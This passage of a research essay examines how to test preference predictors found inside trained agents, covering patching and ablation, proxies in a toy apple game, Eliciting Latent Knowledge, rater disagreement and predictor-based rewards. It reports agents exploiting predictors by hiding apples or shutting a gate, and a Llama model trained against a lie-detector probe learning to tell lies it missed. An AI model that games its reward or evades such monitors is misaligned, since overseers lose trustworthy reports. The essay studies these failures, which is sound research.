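L makes the whole contribution, yet removing it changes nothing because M takes over. Removing E, which contributes nothing directly, eliminates the entire reward.

Later blocks cannot have compensated for replacing the last MLP's output, because only the final normalisation comes after it. The replacement should change the reward by about the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two answers. The effect was small, which suggests that these contributions were similar, or that the normalisation greatly reduced the difference.

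The largest effects also look suspicious. In Skywork, the rewards for the two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 on average, so a change of 30.31 would be surprisingly large if patching only made the preferred answer look more like the rejected one. Because the patch replaced the first MLP's output at every position, the later layers received a mixture of two different answers, which probably disrupted the whole computation.

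Tests of sufficiency can also show less than they seem to. Nadaf added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and hedging, to Skywork's residual stream, and the reward rose linearly with the amount added. For every concept, the slope was between 2.8 and 3 times the direction's alignment with $w$. This pattern would follow from arithmetic alone if the added direction passed straight through to the scoring layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses these concepts to judge answers.

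### A direction that steers choices but isn't needed

A part of the network can be sufficient without being necessary. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, though they studied a language model's own choices between tasks rather than human preferences. They offered Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, recorded which one it did, and used these choices to calculate a score for each task. A linear probe on the activations at the end of a task's prompt predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of 0.87.

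The probe's weights define a direction in the activations. At layer 23, the researchers added this direction over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. As they increased the strength from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, the probability that the model chose the first of these tasks rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

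They then removed the direction from the activations of every token. If $w$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, this replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Removing the direction at layer 23, where steering worked best, still left the model's choice unchanged in 98–99% of pairs. Removing random directions instead left only 75–96% of choices unchanged.

Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that many other directions also encode the choice, so the model can do without this one. Removing a single random direction changed more choices than removing this one did, which counts against another explanation they consider, that removing any one of 5,376 directions is too small a change to matter.

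It is odd that removing random directions has the effect it does, because a random direction should usually capture only a tiny share of an activation. This is possibly because some units in language models have unusually large activations. A random direction overlaps slightly with these units, so removing it could disturb them, while the probe may give them little weight. A fairer control would use random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the probe's direction. Removing several predictive directions at once would test whether some act as backups when only one is removed.

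Better prediction by the probe also did not reliably mean stronger steering along its direction. In Gemma, the probe predicted best at layer 32, not layer 23. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlation was even higher, at 0.95, but steering changed the probability of a choice by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

Steering also changed behaviour other than the choice between tasks. When the researchers added the direction to all tokens at a strength of 5%, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 65%. Subtracting it at the same strength made the model refuse some harmless requests.

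### Backup parts

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that compensate for each other, so researchers also remove parts in pairs. The table shows the expected damage from removing parts X and Y, in invented units.

| How X and Y are related | X removed | Y removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are links in one chain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| They work separately | 2 | 3 | 5 |

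In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy by giving the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model three personas that agree with the user, one out of warmth, one to flatter and one to avoid conflict. For each persona, they found the eight directions that best captured how it shifted the model's activations. Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the shift in behaviour for warmth, 98% for flattery and 40% for conflict avoidance.

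Removing the directions from a persona's own run had little effect. All three personas scored below 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of zeroing the whole layer. This suggests that other directions carry the same information, but the scale also makes low scores more likely, because zeroing a whole layer damages far more than the persona.

Jain and colleagues also removed attention heads in pairs. In one group of heads linked to the warm persona, removing pairs caused little additional damage, which they attribute to the heads compensating for one another. But if two heads were each other's only backup, removing both should cause much more damage than removing either one. The small effect could instead mean that the heads work in sequence, or that there are further backups. Removing heads 9 and 3 in layer 22 together did cause much more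 damage than removing them separately. The researchers interpret this as the two heads doing complementary work, but backups would produce the same pattern. Backup heads are therefore a plausible explanation, but these experiments don't rule out the others.

A more direct method is to remove a part and see which other parts change their output. In the example of E, L and M, removing L would make M's output rise from 0 to 5. If the researcher held M at 0 while removing L, the reward would fall by 5, which is L's direct effect.

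### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces a behaviour. If a network has backups, several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. In the example, E and L alone give a reward of 5, and so do E and M. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the reward could return either pair, although M normally does nothing. A researcher also has to look at the parts' activity in the intact network to find out which pair it normally uses.

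Gilg and colleagues found several directions that predicted the same choices. They removed the probe's direction from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted almost as well as the original on tasks similar to those in training, but their accuracy on topics left out of training collapsed after the first removal. Predictors that do about equally well on familiar examples can therefore differ greatly on new ones. Gilg and colleagues claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers choices, not that it is unique.

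Someone looking for a human preference predictor may also find several parts of an agent that predict the labels equally well. To choose between them, it would be good to have a person next label the states where their predictions differ most.

### A proposed test in the apple game

Wichers ran no intervention of this kind in the apple game. The proposed experiment would copy the suspected part's activation from a state where the human is close to anger into one where the human is calm, then check whether the agent turns on the fence.

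The last hidden layer, where Wichers found the most predictive unit, is a poor place for this test. In a standard DQN, each Q value is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Suppose the unit's weight on the "press" action is 0.8 and the patch raises its activation by 1.5. The Q value for pressing then rises by 1.2, whether the agent is at the fence button or the apple button. A unit in this layer that tracked only the human's mood could not make the agent press one button and leave the other alone. The researcher should also search and patch earlier layers, because later layers can still combine the human's mood with the agent's position.

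The agent must also be one that uses the fence well when nobody interferes. The test would then go as follows:

1. Collect pairs of states from episodes that played no part in the search. In both states, the agent stands at the fence button with the fence off, and the colours and button positions are the same. The human is calm in one state and close to anger in the other. Keep the pairs in which the agent presses the button only when the human is close to anger.
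2. Copy the part's activation from the near-anger state into the calm one. If the agent now presses the button, the part is sufficient.
3. Copy the activation the other way. If the agent no longer presses the button, the part is necessary.
4. Move the agent to the apple button, keep the human calm and copy in the near-anger activation. If the part carries the human's mood, the agent should set off towards the fence button, which is to the left in some states and to the right in others. If the part only makes the agent press whatever is in front of it, the agent will press the apple button.
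5. For comparison, copy activations from other calm states, and patch random parts whose activations change by as much as those of the chosen part.
6. Play whole episodes with the part's activation resampled at every step. The agent should mistime the fence but still collect apples as quickly as before while the human is calm.

With 200 pairs from separate episodes, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Copying a whole layer should always reproduce the action from the other state, because everything after that layer depends on it alone. If it doesn't, the setup has a mistake. If copying the whole layer works but copying the chosen part has no effect in either direction, the agent probably doesn't use that part to time the fence. If the part is sufficient but not necessary, the researcher should look for backups by copying several predictive parts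 together.

However, the near-anger state in each pair will usually show more apples than the calm one, so a successful patch might have copied the apple count instead of the human's mood.

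## Testing whether it is the human's preference or a proxy

In the apple game, the number of apples isn't the only thing that goes along with the human's anger. Suppose a search has found a part of the network that is active when the human is angry, and patching shows that the agent uses this part to time the fence. The part could encode any of the following:

- the human's preference: whether the human minds how much the agent has taken
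- the human's coming action: whether the human is about to take apples back
- the agent's expected reward, which is lower when it stands to lose apples
- a visible cue, such as the number of apples
- what a rater (a person who labels states) would say after looking at the picture
- the agent's own preference, which here means how strongly it favours turning on the fence

If every human tolerates up to five apples, the human's contentment changes together with several possible proxies for it. At three apples, the human is content, no theft is coming, the agent expects plenty of reward, a rater would call the human content, and the agent has no use for the fence. At six apples, all of these are reversed. Collecting more labels from ordinary play doesn't help, because contentment and its proxies also change together in the new states.

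The 2020 data contain one exception. Humans who have just run from the fence also have the label 0, but they aren't about to take anything, so a unit that tracked only the coming theft would give the same output for them as for content humans. If these frightened humans made up 24% of the states labelled 0, that unit would have an AUC of 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88, the same as the best single unit. Wichers doesn't give the real percentage, but anyone who repeats the experiment could score frightened and angry humans separately. This check isn't possible with the 2021 Doom game because its label, whom the human was attacking, was already an action.

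### Cases that separate the candidates

Five cases would be enough to separate every pair of candidates:

1. Humans drawn with wide stripes put up with eight apples. The agent has six.
2. The human is angry about six apples but is behind a gate that stays shut for the rest of the episode.
3. A flash early in the episode means that this human's limit has dropped from five apples to two. The flash is over, and the agent has three apples.
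4. The human is content with three apples, and the episode has two steps left. This needs no change to the game, since the agent's input already includes the remaining time.
5. The human is angry about six apples, but there is no fence button.

The table shows what each candidate predicts. "High" means the part is as active as it is with an ordinary angry human. The rater knows what the stripes and the gate mean but sees only the current picture, so misses the flash.

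| What the part encodes | 1. Tolerant human | 2. Shut gate | 3. Lower limit | 4. Two steps left | 5. No fence button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's preference | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Human's coming action | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
| Agent's expected reward | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| Number of apples | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| What a rater would say | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
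| Agent's preference for the fence | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

No two rows are the same, but real results will be less clear-cut. It helps to scale the part's activation so that 0 is its average with an ordinary content human and 1 is its average with an ordinary angry one. An activation of 0.6 in the first case would then suggest that the part mixes the apple count with something else.

The agent has to encounter gates, flashes and both kinds of stripes during its own training. Otherwise, a wrong result might only mean that it doesn't know what a gate does. The labels for the search should still come from ordinary states, because we want to know what the search finds when the candidates coincide. The third case also needs an agent with memory, which a plain DQN lacks. Gilg and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model's own preferences. When they gave the model an evil persona,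 their probe's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reversed, but the ranking from a baseline that encoded only the text did not.

The shut gate is the hardest case to interpret. An agent gains nothing by tracking the anger of someone who can't act on it, so we would expect a low activation if the argument for learned preferences is right. Reopening the gate occasionally during training could give the agent a reason to keep track. But a predictor that fails here is dangerous whatever the reason, because it treats powerless people as satisfied. If its output were used as the reward, the agent could earn it by shutting the gate.

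If a predictor fails one of these cases, adding a few labelled examples of that case may be enough to fix it. The researcher then needs to test it on a new kind of case. For example, after adding labelled states with gates, they could test it on states where the human is too far away to reach the apples.

### What is true and what a person would believe

When the human is simulated, the label comes from the game's rules, but for real people it usually comes from somebody's judgement, which can be wrong. For example, the agent might hide two of its six apples behind a bush. The human saw it take all six and is angry, but a rater who sees only four apples in the picture marks the human as content.

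*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system can predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the system must in some sense represent the fact that the diamond is gone. The paper therefore proposes training a "reporter", an extra output that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

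This training could produce two very different reporters. The "direct translator" converts the system's knowledge into terms people use. If the system tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in situations that people understand, so training does not favour the translator. If the raters make mistakes, training favours the simulator. For example, if two of 50 labelled apple states are wrong because of the bush, a predictor of the human's real mood matches 48 labels, while a predictor of the rater's judgement matches all 50.

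One improvement is to have someone else create the difficult cases, because a person who hides the apples knows where they are and can label the state correctly. These cases rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. However, Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a reporter could imitate a very careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would answer all these cases correctly and still fail on a trick that no person would understand.

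In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each. One family uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond present in one and missing in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer for both, so these proposals reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video.

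Another family of methods matters more for the searches in trained agents, because it penalises a reporter for relying on too many of the system's activations. The Alignment Research Center objects that it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what a person would believe than to determine what is true. An L1 penalty or a small mask could cause the same problem. In the apple game, a single unit for the number of visible apples might be enough to predict the rater. Predicting the human's real mood might also take a unit for the hidden apples and another for the human's limit. If few of the labelled states involve hidden apples, the extra units reduce the error too little to offset the penalty, and the search finds a predictor of the rater instead.

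A third family of tests relies on gradual changes. For example, the agent might push an apple further and further behind the bush. The rater's answer changes abruptly when the apple disappears from view, but the human's mood doesn't change at all, so a reporter whose answers jump would be suspect. The test fails if the system stores facts so that a small change inside it can correspond to a large change in the world, because an honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

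These counterexamples show what could go wrong, not what usually does. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, because it wants methods that will still work on much more capable systems. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem with diagrams of cause and effect in the agent's training environment and in its beliefs. They too find that an agent can naturally come to give answers that people would judge true instead of honest ones.

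*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments by Mallen and Belrose in which linear probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations even when its output was wrong. This is somewhat encouraging for facts, but those experiments had known answers to check against. For preferences, the closest equivalent is to test on states where the researcher knows a rater would be wrong, such as the state with the bush.

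*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training the model with evaluators that range from poor to good and telling it how good each one is. After training, the developers would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training, and a human simulator might extend it differently from a direct translator.

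### Whose preferences

Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven datasets in which people chose the better of two answers from a language model or, in one case, from Reddit users. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features, about four of them active per pair, on the differences between the paired answers. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then used a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

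On average, these features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained for the purpose. They miss part of what people responded to, but they reveal clear conflicts between datasets. On Reddit, an informal style raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and a witty one-liner raised it by 3. Raters for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons, marked down flippant jokes, and raters for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics, disliked informality more than any other feature.

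The datasets also differed on refusals. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, and it picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a standard test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the votes on 1,000 of the most affected pairs, it scored 46.2%. So a predictor can accurately reflect its raters' preferences and still be something nobody should use as a reward.

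The datasets also differ in their questions and in how the answers were produced, so some of the conflict comes from the setting. The same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike it in a conversation about abortion. But people also differ within one dataset. In Community Alignment, which records who gave each judgement, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

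Labels can contain proxies too. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to the environment seems an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A predictor trained on these labels might learn to give answers that emphasise sustainability lower scores even when it is relevant.

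Each label used to search an agent's network must therefore identify whose preference it describes. Suppose that two people own the garden, and one tolerates three apples while the other tolerates seven. At five apples, half the labels are "satisfied" and half are "unsatisfied". A predictor trained on the pooled labels would give about 0.5, which is wrong for both owners. It would be better to include the owner's identity in the predictor's input and report its accuracy for each owner. How to weigh one owner's annoyance against the other's is a separate question that searching the network can't settle.

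### Using the predictor as a reward

An agent trained on a predictor changes which states the predictor scores. Suppose a predictor is right in 95% of ordinary states, but in 1% it scores an angry human as content. If the agent finds a way to stay in that 1%, the predictor will be wrong nearly all the time, even though the predictor itself hasn't changed.

In the apple game, the agent could exploit each proxy in a different way. If the predictor tracks the human's upcoming action, the agent can shut the gate. If it tracks the visible apples, or what a rater would say, the agent can hide apples behind the bush. If it tracks the agent's own expected reward, the agent is rewarded for being in states where it used to expect a lot of apples, whatever the human thinks of them.

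Neither Wichers nor *Extraction of human preferences* trained an agent on an extracted predictor, so the evidence comes from language models and concerns targets other than human preferences. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B. One pair of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair scored its retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score just by changing its own activations.

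The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model by itself accounted for only 10 of those 58 percentage points. The corrections accounted for another 13, and the other 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which seemed to make it more careful in the rest of its answer. The original model, without this training, made roughly 31% fewer false claims when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections. Much of the gain came from using the probes as monitors rather than from training on them.

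Prasad and colleagues found few side effects. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just learned to say less. It stayed within one point of the original on nine of ten standard tests and lost two points on the tenth, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. The reward probes chose corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's, although this check used a single training run. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a large model check every correction with web searches.

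The reward still depended on a rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, which labelled the examples used to train the probes. Gemini also judged the final results with the same prompts and tools. If it consistently accepted some kind of false claim, training could have encouraged such claims without this showing up in the evaluation. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

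Training on a predictor can also go badly wrong. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a linear probe to detect answers that contradicted the information a language model had been given. Simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth unless the probe flagged it. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, then learned from their choices through either GRPO, in which it wrote its own answers and learned from their scores, or DPO, in which it learned only from a fixed set of answer pairs.

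| Training method | Lies the probe caught before training | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The second row shows how little a predictor's initial accuracy can mean. The raters' choices followed a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the probe catches a proportion $p$ of lies, an average lie earns

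$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

With $p$ at 0.57, that is 0.29, much less than the 1 earned by telling the truth. A model that could not predict which lies the probe would catch should have become honest. The model instead learned to tell lies that the probe missed, and almost all of its answers after training scored below the probe's threshold. Many of them still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms.

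Cundy and Gleave found three things that helped keep models honest. The first was a more sensitive probe. GRPO mostly produced honest models when the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, which meant wrongly flagging about 1% of truthful answers. The second was a strong penalty for departing from the original model, which worked even when the probe caught only about 70% of lies. The third was using DPO, which kept lies below 25% for realistic probes, probably because the model couldn't try out answers and see which ones scored highly. Wichers's proposed loop is closer to GRPO, since the agent explores and collects reward as it goes.

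Freezing the network doesn't explain why one project succeeded and the other partly failed, because Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model's activations. Freezing stops the agent from changing what the predictor reads for a given state or answer, but the agent can still look for states or answers that the predictor scores wrongly. The incentives differed, though. Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred lies that went undetected, while Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured a false correction only when the probes made an error. An agent that still earns reward for apples while also trying to satisfy the predictor would have incentives more like those of Cundy and Gleave's model.

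A researcher could easily try the missing step in the apple game, because the rules give the human's true mood in every state. They could freeze a copy of the agent, train with the extracted predictor as the reward, and pause at intervals to collect 500 new states. For each batch, they would compare the average predicted satisfaction with the real proportion of states in which the human is satisfied. If the prediction rises from 60% to 95% while the real figure falls from 58% to 40%, the agent is exploiting the predictor. The researcher could also test whether comparing the predictor with a second one, trained on different labels and never used as a reward, could give a warning when the true mood is unknown. AUC is less useful here because it can't be calculated if the human is content in all 500 states, which could happen if training works very well.
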